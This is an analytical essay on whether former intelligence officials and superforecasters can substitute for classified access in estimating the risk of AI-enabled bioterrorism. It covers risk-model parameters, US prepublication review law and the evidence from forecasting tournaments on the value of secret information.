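# Former intelligence officials and forecasters as substitutes for classified access in estimates of AI misuse

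## What an estimate of AI misuse needs and which parts are secret

An estimate of AI misuse is the probability, usually for one year, that someone will carry out a catastrophic attack with the help of an AI system. AI companies and governments want such estimates because they have to decide which safeguards a system needs before its release. Much of the published work concerns biological attacks, above all epidemics that people start on purpose, and several AI companies now test their systems for skills that could help with one. These tests measure only the system, but the probability of an attack also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic, how many of them could do it, and how often the authorities catch them in time. Governments keep some of this information secret.

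Researchers outside government cannot see secret information, so they ask former intelligence and defence officials, specialists in biosecurity (protection against the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous organisms) and generalists with strong forecasting records to put numbers on the risk of AI misuse. How well these panels can substitute for that information depends on how much of what an estimate needs is secret.

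### The parts of an estimate

In a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a six-parameter model of attacks by individuals and groups of up to five people. Any estimate of this sort has to answer much the same questions:

- How many people have the training and the means to act?
- What share of them would try in a given year? This share is the attempt rate.
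- What share would the police, the intelligence services or the suppliers of materials stop?
- How much does AI help? The usual term is uplift, the improvement in a person's success at a task that access to AI brings.
- How much harm follows? For an epidemic, this means the chance that the disease spreads and the number of people it would kill.

AI affects the calculation by changing the other numbers in it. It may raise the share of people who can do the technical work, and more people may try once success looks more likely. Researchers therefore start with a baseline risk, the yearly probability of the harm before any assumed change in AI capability, and then estimate how much a given amount of uplift would change it.

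The yearly probability is roughly the product of the parts, so a tenfold error in one part produces a tenfold error in the result. Even an excellent experiment on uplift does not correct a bad guess about the attempt rate.

### Which parts outsiders can measure

The number of capable people is the easiest part of the estimate to study using public sources. Righetti sorts the population by education, from people with doctorates in laboratory biology to people with no scientific degree, and public statistics give the rough size of each group. Researchers can also study the harm from an epidemic openly, by examining past epidemics and modeling new ones, although specialists still disagree about how reliably a given pathogen would spread after a release.

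Outsiders can measure uplift too, at least in principle, by giving the same task to people with and without access to an AI system and comparing the results. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, describes testing that lags behind the systems. One participant observed that the research then shaping policy dated from 2024 and had used models from 2022. Laboratory work also relies on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, and written tests measure little of it. These are problems of time, money and method that a security clearance would not solve.

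Some of this evidence may still become secret. Participants at the same meeting proposed publishing general findings on uplift and sharing the sensitive details through protected channels. The US government has gone further on cyberattacks. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), tells several agencies to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The provision doesn't cover biology, but it means that even evidence of how much AI helps can be classified.

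Some of the information needed to estimate what share of plots are stopped is public. Outsiders can find out whether companies that make DNA to order check their customers, but not how often or how intelligence services have noticed plots early, because publishing that would show future plotters what to avoid.

Of the inputs to an estimate, the attempt rate depends most on intelligence. Public sources record some attempts, such as those of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that tried and failed several times in the 1990s to make and use biological weapons, but the public list is probably incomplete. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research organisation RAND and a former director at the US National Security Council, testified in September 2023 that non-state actors had attempted strategic-scale attacks with biological weapons more than once and had never succeeded. He added that there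 had been "fairly recent close-ish calls within the classified record" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-136*). He didn't say how many there were, when they happened or how close they came, so nobody can derive an attempt rate from his remark, but it suggests that an outsider who counts only the public cases will count too few.

Governments are a separate source of risk, and estimating that risk depends even more on secrets. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), noted that the US State Department has concerns about the possible biological weapons capabilities of North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. States hide what such programmes contain and what their leaders intend to do with them, and foreign intelligence services try to find out. Righetti leaves out state programmes and says they need a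 separate analysis. Leaving them out makes the problem easier for an outsider, and it also narrows what a cleared official could add, because an agency can have files only on people it has noticed, and someone working alone may do little that it would notice.

### Classified information and who may see it

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to approved people who need it for their work. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the basic American rules. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, it falls into one of eight categories, and the official can describe the damage to national security that its release could reasonably be expected to cause. The categories include intelligence sources and methods, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.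 The three levels of classification, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, correspond to damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage.

A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with classified information. To see any of that information, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which means that their work requires that particular information. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines has no right to read reports about terrorists' interest in biology. A reader can therefore infer very little about what a panelist knows of the attempt rate from the fact that the panelist had a clearance.

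Two further rules matter to anyone who hopes to work only from public material. Information stays classified even after someone discloses it without permission, and officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that meets the ordinary standard for classification. Basic scientific research cannot be classified unless it clearly relates to national security, which is one reason outsiders can study the biology of epidemics more easily than they can study the people who might want to start one.

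Here, a former official is someone who once had classified access through intelligence, defence or security work and no longer has it for that work. A cleared reviewer has access now and uses it to judge a question or an estimate.

### How panels produce numbers and how to score them

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities or quantities from specialists. The organisers define an event precisely, such as a deliberately caused epidemic that kills more than a stated number of people within a stated period. Each specialist then gives a probability, often with a range and a written reason. Many panels also include superforecasters, who are generalists with high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They may know little biology, but organisers include them because they have a record of turning mixed evidence into good probabilities.

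A forecaster's record has two aspects, calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 events, about 20 of them should occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated just by quoting the long-run average for every question. The Brier score reflects both aspects. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the questions, so lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it does not happen, the same forecasts score 0.81 and 0.36, so the bolder forecast is penalized more for being wrong.

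Scoring forecasts against outcomes works well for questions that come up often and resolve soon, but it fails for catastrophes. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), specialists gave a median yearly risk of 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% when they assumed an advance in AI. Suppose two forecasters gave these two figures for the same risk. After a year with no epidemic, the lower forecast would score 0.000009 and the higher one 0.000225. Both are close to the perfect score of zero, even though one forecast is five times the other.

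Waiting longer helps surprisingly little. A quiet year has a probability of 0.985 if the true risk is 1.5%, and 0.997 if it is 0.3%. Each quiet year therefore multiplies the odds of the higher figure against the lower one by 0.985/0.997, or about 0.988. Over fifty years,

(0.985/0.997)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.55,

which favours the lower figure by about 1.8 to 1. A person who began with no preference between the two would, after half a century without an attack, give the lower figure a probability of about 65%. Odds of 20 to 1 would take almost 250 quiet years. A single epidemic, by contrast, would shift the odds five to one towards the higher figure, but nobody wants to wait for that evidence.

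Even this calculation is generous. It assumes that the risk stays the same for fifty years, but AI systems change within months. Many forecasts in this field are also conditional, which means they give a probability assuming that some other event has happened, such as an AI system reaching a certain level of skill. If that event never happens, the forecast can't be scored. Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that checking predictions of rare events against the past reveals little about how good the predictions are.

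Attempts and near misses should be more common than successful attacks, so forecasts about them would be easier to check. But according to Alstott, the record of these cases is partly classified. Outsiders therefore lack an input to the estimate and one of the few ways to test it.

### Three claims behind the word "substitute"

People who propose a panel in place of classified access may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

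Under the information claim, former officials' open estimates reflect secret facts they know. An official who once read reports of failed plots might give a higher attempt rate than a university biologist would, without explaining why. If the claim is right, former officials should hardly differ from other specialists on the death toll of an epidemic, but should differ more on the parts of the estimate that rest on intelligence. Their answers on those parts should also be closer to those of reviewers with security clearances, but less so as their knowledge ages. A higher number would prove little by itself, because people who have spent a career looking for threats may simply expect to find more of them.

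The judgement claim depends less on what the panelists remember. It holds that former officials have a trained sense of threats even without the facts, such as a feel for how often a group that talks about a weapon goes on to seek one. The claim can be tested with questions on which no panelist has relevant secrets and whose answers later become public. Former officials should then earn lower Brier scores than specialists without their background, and should keep that advantage long after they leave government. The Senate hearing gives some reason for caution. Dewey Murdick, a former chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security, said in his opening statement that the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was already extremely low and that other measures probably deserved higher priority. Alstott, answering a senator's question later in the hearing, called information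 barriers the last barriers to biological weapons and said they would keep coming down as the technology changed. Both men had worked on national security inside government and still disagreed about what AI changes, so a career of that kind may improve people's judgement without leading them to the same conclusions.

The dispensability claim is that good forecasters do as well without secrets as officials do with them. The best evidence for it would be a contest in which people with and without classified access answer the same questions on the same dates and earn similar Brier scores over many questions. Such a contest can only use questions that resolve within a reasonable time, and newspapers cover many of those events in detail. Similar scores would therefore not show whether public sources are enough to estimate the attempt rate, where the cases missing from those sources may be the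 ones that matter most.

More than one of these claims can be true. For example, former officials might bring secret facts to a panel that would have reached the same estimate without those facts. If forecasters need the secrets, the value of former officials depends on the first two claims. The information claim favours people who left government recently and worked on the threat in question, while an analyst who retired fifteen years ago may serve just as well under the judgement claim.

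## What former officials can bring to an open panel

A hypothetical former analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) spent several years reading reports about terrorists' interest in biological weapons and left in 2021. Researchers invite her to join an anonymous online panel estimating the chance that someone will use AI to cause an epidemic. Most of the other panelists put the yearly risk near 0.3%, but she thinks it is closer to 2%. She must work out what she can legally tell the researchers, and readers of the published estimate must decide how much weight to give her figure.

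### The duty to submit writing for review

Nearly five million people had to sign the US government's standard nondisclosure agreement when the government revised it in about 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. Many intelligence officials also promise to show the government what they write about their work before anyone else sees it. This prepublication review is meant to catch secrets that an author would otherwise give away by accident.

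The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without submitting it for the prepublication review his agreement required. The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained nothing classified. The Supreme Court's majority held that he had still broken his agreement and had to hand over his profits. They reasoned that a former officer can't safely judge alone what is harmful, because the agency knows more about which details could expose a source. Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, argued that a book without classified information had not damaged the confidentiality the agreement was meant to protect. Under the majority's ruling, the analyst could break her agreement even if she revealed nothing classified.

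Five former employees of US security agencies later challenged the whole prepublication review system on free-speech grounds and lost. The Fourth Circuit's *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (2021) upheld the review rules of the CIA, the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. The judges compared review to a funnel, in which authors submit everything that might contain secrets and the agencies remove only the parts that do. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to *Edgar v. Haines*, a summary by the Knight Institute, one of the two organisations that represented the employees. That month, Unredacted's *SCOTUS Refusal to Hear Prepublication Review Case* (2022) pointed out that ODNI's instructions still dated from 2016, although Congress had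 called for an update in 2017.

The employees said that review had delayed, cut or discouraged their writing. Richard Immerman waited about six months for a decision on his history of the CIA, appealed, and eventually published roughly 80% of what the agencies had first wanted to cut. Melvin Goodman, who left the CIA in 1990, waited eleven months for the review of a recent book. Mark Fallon turned down offers to write opinion pieces because of possible delays and objections. The court did not test these accounts, but it agreed that the rules could reasonably lead a former official to self-censor.

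Former officials who know the most about a threat have the most material to get cleared, and they can turn down a panel more easily than a book contract. Those who accept an invitation may therefore be the ones with the least relevant knowledge.

### Whether a survey answer needs review

The CIA's current guidance, *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, defines publication as any form of communication to anyone outside the review board, except officials the agency has authorised. Its examples include speeches, blogs and tattoos. The review requirement covers intelligence-related material, including topics that a former officer had classified access to but did not work on day to day. An older CIA regulation, *Agency Prepublication Review of Certain Material Prepared for Public Dissemination* (2010), set the threshold for personal works at "communicating information to one or more persons".

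Neither text makes an exception for bare numbers or anonymous answers. Read literally, they require the analyst to get approval before she enters 2% in the survey form, because sending her answer to the researchers is already a disclosure, even if readers never see her name.

Reviewers might not object to the number, because the CIA checks former employees' work only for classified information, and a personal forecast does not state what any report contained. *Snepp* may also have limits. *Constitutionality of Regulations Requiring Prepublication Clearance of Books by Former Iranian Hostages*, a legal memorandum on another agency's rules, concluded that courts would refuse to enforce broad clearance rules in many situations, including when people without regular access to classified information express personal opinions. The analyst had regular access, so this argument would not help her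 much.

Former officials take a greater risk when they answer questions about the past than when they make forecasts. If a survey asks how many groups have tried to obtain a pathogen in the last ten years, an honest answer may reveal a secret count. Even in résumés, the CIA tells former officers to replace exact budget and staff figures with words such as "hundreds" or "several". Former officials may also have less freedom than a university biologist to cite a newspaper report about a foiled plot. The 2010 regulation lets the agency forbid a reference to public material if a citation by someone who held the author's old position might confirm a secret. The Fourth Circuit accepted this reasoning because the public tends to believe a former insider who repeats a rumour.

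Other agencies have narrower rules. The Fourth Circuit's opinion describes the rules of ODNI, the Department of Defense and the NSA. The Department of Justice's *Prepublication review* (2011) sets out the rule for that department and the FBI. Neither *Snepp* nor *Edgar* dealt with a survey, so the last column below shows only how the wording of each rule would apply to a survey.

| Former employer | What the person must submit | Would a forecast about AI and epidemics need review? |
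|---|---|---|
| CIA | Intelligence-related communications, including those on topics where the person had classified access | Yes, on a literal reading, if biological threats were such a topic |
| ODNI | Any publication that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | Probably, if a survey answer counts as a publication |
| Department of Defense | Official department information on military or national security matters that the person intends to release | Probably not, if the forecast uses only public sources |
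| NSA | Material that may not meet the rule against publishing classified or unapproved information | Only in case of doubt |
| Department of Justice and FBI | Material that the person's own nondisclosure agreement covers, but not information gained entirely outside the job | Probably not, if the forecast uses only such outside information |

People who had access to intelligence from especially sensitive sources sign an additional form, whichever agency they worked for. It requires review of any writing that describes this intelligence or that they have reason to believe derives from it. An official who raises an estimate because of this intelligence would have trouble arguing that the form doesn't apply.

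Two former officials at the same workshop can also be under different rules for live discussion. The Justice Department lets people join a news interview or panel discussion that they cannot prepare for, unless they have reason to expect to touch on protected information. The CIA's 2010 regulation requires a former employee to first give the board a summary of the topics and points likely to come up, even if nothing is in writing.

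Review delays cause many panels more trouble than censorship does. Organisers often run several rounds, in which panelists answer, read one another's reasons and revise. The 2010 regulation sets 30 days as the general deadline for a decision and requires authors to resubmit written work at each stage of its development. According to the current guidance, a review can take weeks or months. A former officer who follows these rules strictly can't change her answer overnight. Organisers could send out the questions months ahead, so that former officials can clear a range of answers and a draft of their reasons before the first round.

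Nuclear weapons fall under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes data on their design and manufacture Restricted Data from the moment the data exist, without any decision by an official. The Act applies alongside the ordinary classification system, and one department's rules on classified information, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), state that they do not affect the Act's procedures. The Act doesn't cover biology, so it matters mainly to panels that also ask about nuclear attacks.

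In Britain, section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a criminal offence for current and former members of the intelligence services to disclose, without authority, any information about security or intelligence that they obtained through their work. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the disclosure did damage, although they must for most other civil servants. The section also covers statements that purport to disclose such information. A former official who gives a panel an estimate of 2% without explanation probably falls outside the section, but one who attributes the estimate to files they read might not, even if the files contained nothing to support it.

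### What an official knows and how quickly it ages

Most former officials, unlike the invented analyst, did not work on the relevant subject. The five people who brought the *Edgar* case included a Marine Corps officer with a Secret clearance and a historian who had spent two years at ODNI. All five would count as former officials on a panel, but nothing in the court's account suggests that any of them had seen files on biological weapons.

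Organisers can ask panelists which threats they worked on and when they left. The answers may be vague, because the CIA's advice on résumés rules out specific countries, the names of smaller offices and technical details, so researchers may have to take a panelist's expertise on trust.

Departing officials also leave their files behind. The rules of the Information Security Oversight Office (2011), which supervises the classification system, require a final briefing that reminds them to return all classified documents and not to disclose their contents. The analyst therefore works from her memory of reports she last read in 2021. If one of them described an alarming plot and a later report showed that the source had invented it, she would probably never learn of the correction.

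Some of a former official's knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. The aims of a long-lived group may change little in five years, although police may have arrested its members in the meantime. But if she left government before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, she has read no secret reporting on what would-be attackers do with it or its successors. A panelist who tests AI models for a living knows more about that part of the question from open work. A survey that asks only for the overall risk combines her best-informed judgement with her least-informed one, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

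Former officials' later jobs may also influence their judgment. Many join contractors, research institutes or technology companies. An employer that sells biological defences gains when people take the threat seriously, while an AI company has reasons both to play down the danger of its products and to stress the need for rules that it can meet. Ties to a former agency can also influence officials. Timothy Edgar, the first-named plaintiff in the case, did not contest cuts to his book, partly because he wanted to stay on good terms with ODNI's reviewers. None of this shows that a particular forecast is biased, but readers cannot check for these influences when the panel is anonymous.

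### What readers can infer from the analyst's 2%

Even if the reviewers approve the number, the analyst's written reasons will have to leave out any classified fact that persuaded her. She can write that she takes the intentions of some groups more seriously than her colleagues do, but she can't say which groups or what they did.

Readers can at least calculate how strong her evidence would have to be. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the number of times more probable the evidence is if an attack is coming than if it is not. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. A probability of 0.3% corresponds to odds of 0.003/0.997, and one of 2% to odds of 0.02/0.98, so the ratio is

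(0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.003/0.997) ≈ 6.8.

Anyone who starts at 0.3% and accepts the former official's estimate of 2% is assuming that she has seen evidence about seven times more likely if an attack is coming than if one is not.

Secret reports of failed plots would rarely be that strong. Suppose public sources list three serious attempts over some period, all failures, and the other panelists base their 0.3% estimate on them. If each attempt's chance of success stays fixed, the risk rises in proportion to the number of attempts. A 2% risk would then require 20 attempts, 17 of them secret. Two secret near misses would raise the total to five and the risk to only 0.5%.

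Even this overstates the effect, because a longer run of failures is also evidence that success is harder. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2), or 1/5 after three failures and 1/22 after twenty. Multiplying each chance by the number of attempts gives 3/5 and 20/22, an increase of about half, so 17 hidden failures would raise the risk from 0.3% to about 0.45%. To justify 2%, the analyst would need to know something more specific, such as that one group came very close or that a capable group is active now.

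She may know exactly that. She may also be a pessimist who gives high numbers to every question about terrorism, or she may be relying on a threat that ended in 2022. Studies of security officials have found many of them overconfident, which is another reason for caution. If a reader gives a 25% chance to the idea that her 2% reflects sound and current evidence, and would otherwise stay at 0.3%, the combined estimate is

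0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 0.3% ≈ 0.7%.

With a 75% chance, it is about 1.6%. The result depends mostly on how much the reader trusts someone whose name and evidence are both hidden. Some methods are designed to identify an informed minority by asking panelists to predict one another's answers, but they require more than a single probability from each person.

Classified information can also lower a forecast. An official who has read hundreds of reports about people who talked about biological weapons and never acquired any may reasonably forecast less than 0.3%. Readers would find that forecast just as hard to interpret, and they may overlook it because 0.1% stands out much less next to 0.3% than 2% does.

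### What former officials say in public about AI and biology

Former officials who speak about this risk under their own names tend to describe it in words rather than probabilities. Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, told a conference in late 2024 that she was "very concerned" about terrorists or hostile states using AI for biological weapons. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, also quoted her as calling the misuse of AI models to learn how to create such weapons "a real and genuine threat". She gave no probability in the quoted remarks. "Very concerned" could describe someone who puts the yearly risk at 2%, or someone who puts it at 0.02% but has thought about how many people would die, so nobody can score the phrase against events. Judging by her title, she probably knew more about technology than about terrorists' plans, though we can't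 tell from it which reports she read.

In the same article, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that AI in the life sciences could be "98% or 99% good" if society manages it well, with the remaining 1% or 2% extremely bad. He was weighing benefits against harms, though a hasty reader could mistake his percentages for a forecast of the chance of an attack.

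The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) presents the collective judgement of a privately funded body of former senior policymakers. After a public meeting in June 2026, the commission added AI as the sixteenth technology priority in its programme for US biodefense. Its summary says that large language models can now give useful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, and it recommends spending on disease surveillance, vaccines and drugs, tests of AI models and the screening of DNA orders. Outsiders can test this claim about what the models can do, but the summary adds nothing to the public record of who might want to use them. The commission's members may be good judges of what the government should buy, but the summary gives neither a probability of an attack nor the attempt rate needed for a risk model.

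AI companies have recruited former officials too. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council whose members included former senators and former defence and intelligence officials. If members of such a council give the company probabilities in private, they may improve its decisions, but researchers building open estimates cannot use those figures.

Former officials' public statements lack numbers partly because people who speak at conferences or write policy briefs are seldom asked for them. Security specialists will give percentages when asked, as they did in 2005 for Senator Richard Lugar's survey on attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Panel organisers can therefore get numerical estimates from former officials, even if the reasons behind them stay vague.

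### The case for trained judgement

A former official may still be worth inviting even if every secret she knows is out of date. People who have followed plots for years learn how they usually fail. Members quarrel, money runs out, a supplier becomes suspicious, or the one person with the right skills leaves. A biologist who asks only whether a task is technically possible may overlook these problems and overestimate the chance of success. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but still failed with biological weapons. An experienced analyst would probably find that less surprising than a laboratory scientist would.

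Analysts also learn to doubt their sources. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an informant code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. His story was false, but it became part of the American case for war. Someone who remembers this will ask how many independent sources support an alarming report, while an outsider who hears of "close-ish calls within the classified record" may simply accept the remark. The episode also counts against the claim about judgement, because some trained analysts with full access to the reporting believed him.

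Experience of detection may be the most useful thing former officials can offer, since public sources cover it so little. A former official knows roughly how the authorities learn of plots, whether through relatives, informers, suppliers or intercepted messages, and how often agencies fail to pass on a warning. She can use this to judge what share of plots the authorities would stop, without recalling any particular case. Explaining her judgement is harder, because the CIA, for example, requires approval for commentary on operations and tradecraft, the working methods of intelligence.

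Such judgement should last longer than knowledge of particular groups, because people conspire in much the same ways from one decade to the next. But AI could weaken it. Many plots fail because the plotters need help from other people, who may refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. If an AI system can replace some of those helpers, a plot will involve fewer people and produce fewer warnings. An official who relies on the old pattern will then overestimate how many plots the authorities catch.

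## Whether access to secrets makes forecasts more accurate

The dispensability claim is that good forecasters can do just as well without secrets, which would make the analyst's old secrets matter less. Its supporters often cite the statistic that superforecasters with only public sources beat intelligence analysts with classified access by about 30%. The figure comes from a real contest, but superforecasters were only a small part of the winning side, and much of the margin probably had little to do with secrets.

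### The tournaments and the classified market

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Between 2011 and 2015, its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE) held yearly tournaments in which teams of researchers competed to get the most accurate forecasts from a crowd. In September 2011, for example, forecasters had to predict who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project won. Its leaders, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited more than 2,000 people and asked them for probabilities directly, a method researchers call a prediction poll. They taught some volunteers to use base rates and watch for common biases, put people into teams, and gave more weight to forecasters with good records. Each year they named the top 2% superforecasters and had them work together.

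Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies were running their own forecasting experiment. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened on the agencies' classified network in 2010. People in a prediction market trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 sells for $0.60, the price implies a roughly 60% chance of the event. The classified market used points instead of money. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it before its funding ran out in 2020, though only several hundred took part regularly. One official interviewed for the paper estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports.

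### Where the 30% came from

On 1 November 2013, Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing an unnamed participant in the project, wrote that the top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. NPR repeated the figure the next spring. The Washington Times (2014) then described the project as a test of whether the average person could out-predict experts with inside information, although the figure it gave was for the top 1% of forecasters.

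The study that people now cite for the claim is a paper that Seth Goldstein, the programme's manager at IARPA, and three colleagues circulated in 2015. It compared the classified market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran in both between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The research consultancy Arb reviewed the paper in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and reported the average errors, measured with a version of the Brier score. The classified market scored 0.23 and the project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

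Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's methods, give the exact figure as 34.7% and admit that their website had described the result imprecisely. They also note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so his source must have had other data in mind, perhaps from the year before. They don't know what he saw.

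Goldstein's team also did not compare analysts with superforecasters. The project's best method combined answers from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, and a representative of Good Judgment later confirmed to Arb that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. Mellers and her colleagues had described the result in a 2017 article as a win for superforecasters. Their version has some indirect support from the tournament year after the one Goldstein's team studied, when a market open only to superforecasters did about as well as the same best method. Superforecasters might therefore have beaten the classified market too, but nobody has published a direct comparison.

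### How alike the two sides were

Both sides forecast the same questions, but almost everything else about the comparison differed. The project's best method took the latest forecasts from selected volunteers, gave more weight to volunteers with good records and suitable test results, and then moved the combined figure closer to 0 or 1, a step called extremizing. Extremizing can help when each person knows only part of the evidence, because their average is then more cautious than a forecast from someone who knew all of it. Goldstein's team picked the method after seeing the results, though they reported that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it. The classified market did not weight forecasters by their records or test results, and markets tend to work poorly when few people trade.

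Two less famous results from the same paper are better evidence about the value of secrets. The Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market for volunteers without classified access, which did about as well as the classified market. The plain average of the project's poll did notably worse than the classified market. The project's lead therefore seems to depend a lot on how its researchers combined the answers. If the agencies had polled their analysts and processed the answers in the same way, they might have closed much of the gap.

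The two markets tied on accuracy, and comparing them is the closest thing to a fair test of whether forecasters need classified access. Both used similar platforms and the same questions, but only participants in the classified market could read secret reports. If those reports had helped a great deal, the classified market should have been more accurate.

But other differences between the groups could have hidden an advantage from access to secrets. The project's volunteers had signed up to forecast and received gift cards worth $150 for a year's work, according to a commenter on Arb's review. Analysts used the market on top of their ordinary jobs, and some may have treated it as a game or a break. They also chose their own questions. Another commenter, Christian Ruhl, noted that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. The analysts who had read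 the relevant files may therefore not have traded on the questions where those files would have helped.

Access can also make forecasts less accurate. Ruhl cites experiments on the secrecy heuristic, the tendency to trust information more because it is secret. Analysts who give a weak secret report too much weight can forecast less accurately than a newspaper reader who never saw it. A tie between forecasters with and without access might therefore mean that the secrets were useless, or that analysts gained accuracy from some secrets and lost as much by trusting others too far.

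My reading of this evidence would be too strong if it ignored how thin it is.

The evidence comes from 139 questions in a single year and an unpublished paper. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting research, concludes that new methods have outperformed highly trained analysts but that much of the literature remains immature. On questions like these, access to secrets probably gave analysts a modest advantage at most, and better ways of collecting and combining forecasts could outweigh it.

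### Forecasts from analysts' own reports

Analysts normally write reports instead of trading shares, so a market may understate how accurately they forecast. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared the classified market with 41 reports that US agencies had produced between October 2012 and May 2014. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so the researchers turned the reports' forecasts into 99 questions and asked five experienced analysts to estimate the probability that the reports implied for each question. On average, the market's probabilities missed the outcome by 0.302 and the reports' implied probabilities missed it by 0.416.

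Both sides had classified access, so the result compares their methods and doesn't show whether secrets improve forecasts. It is also open to doubt, because the readers gave their own forecasts before they opened each report, and David Mandel, a Canadian psychologist, later showed that those forecasts influenced how they interpreted it. Readers who forecast less accurately also made the reports look less accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. Mandel also found that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's.

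The five analysts could revise their own forecasts after reading a secret report. The revised forecast was more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that chance could easily explain. In 37 cases, they moved away from the report's conclusion, and 32 of those revisions were improvements. The facts and arguments in a report may have helped them more than its forecast did. All five already had access to secret material, though, so an outsider might have learned more from the same reports.

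Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found much better results in Canada. They scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had attached numbers to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, and specialists from outside the division judged what had happened. In 94% of cases the forecast was on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was

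0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

Someone who answered every question with the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240. The analysts gained 0.182 by telling likely events from unlikely ones and lost 0.016 through imperfect calibration. Most of that loss came from underconfidence, so they could have scored better by giving more extreme probabilities.

These figures are impressive, but nobody gave the same questions to people without classified access. One published forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and a well-read outsider might have given the same estimate. The analysts also wrote their own forecasts, and some of the events may have been easy to predict. Mandel and Barnes left out the roughly one-fifth of numerical forecasts whose outcomes were unclear, although the score rose only to 0.090 when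 they included them with partial marks.

The Canadian scale also had no value between 0 and 10%. An analyst who put the chance of a war at 0.3% and one who put it at 1.5% would both have had to choose between "impossible" and 10%. Almost all estimates of catastrophic AI misuse fall between 0 and 10%.

### Officials who answer a survey

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports a much less favourable result. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, which produced 63,130 judgements. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were about future events.

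When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys online were about as overconfident as the officials.

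The contrast with Canada is probably due largely to the setting. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions, their managers reviewed their work, and they knew they would have to defend it. The officials Friedman surveyed answered quickly, alone and on many subjects, and he cautions that the surveys measure intuition, not the quality of official analysis. A former official on an anonymous panel is between the two, since she may have days to think and can often read other panelists' reasons, but she has no files, no manager and no reputation at stake.

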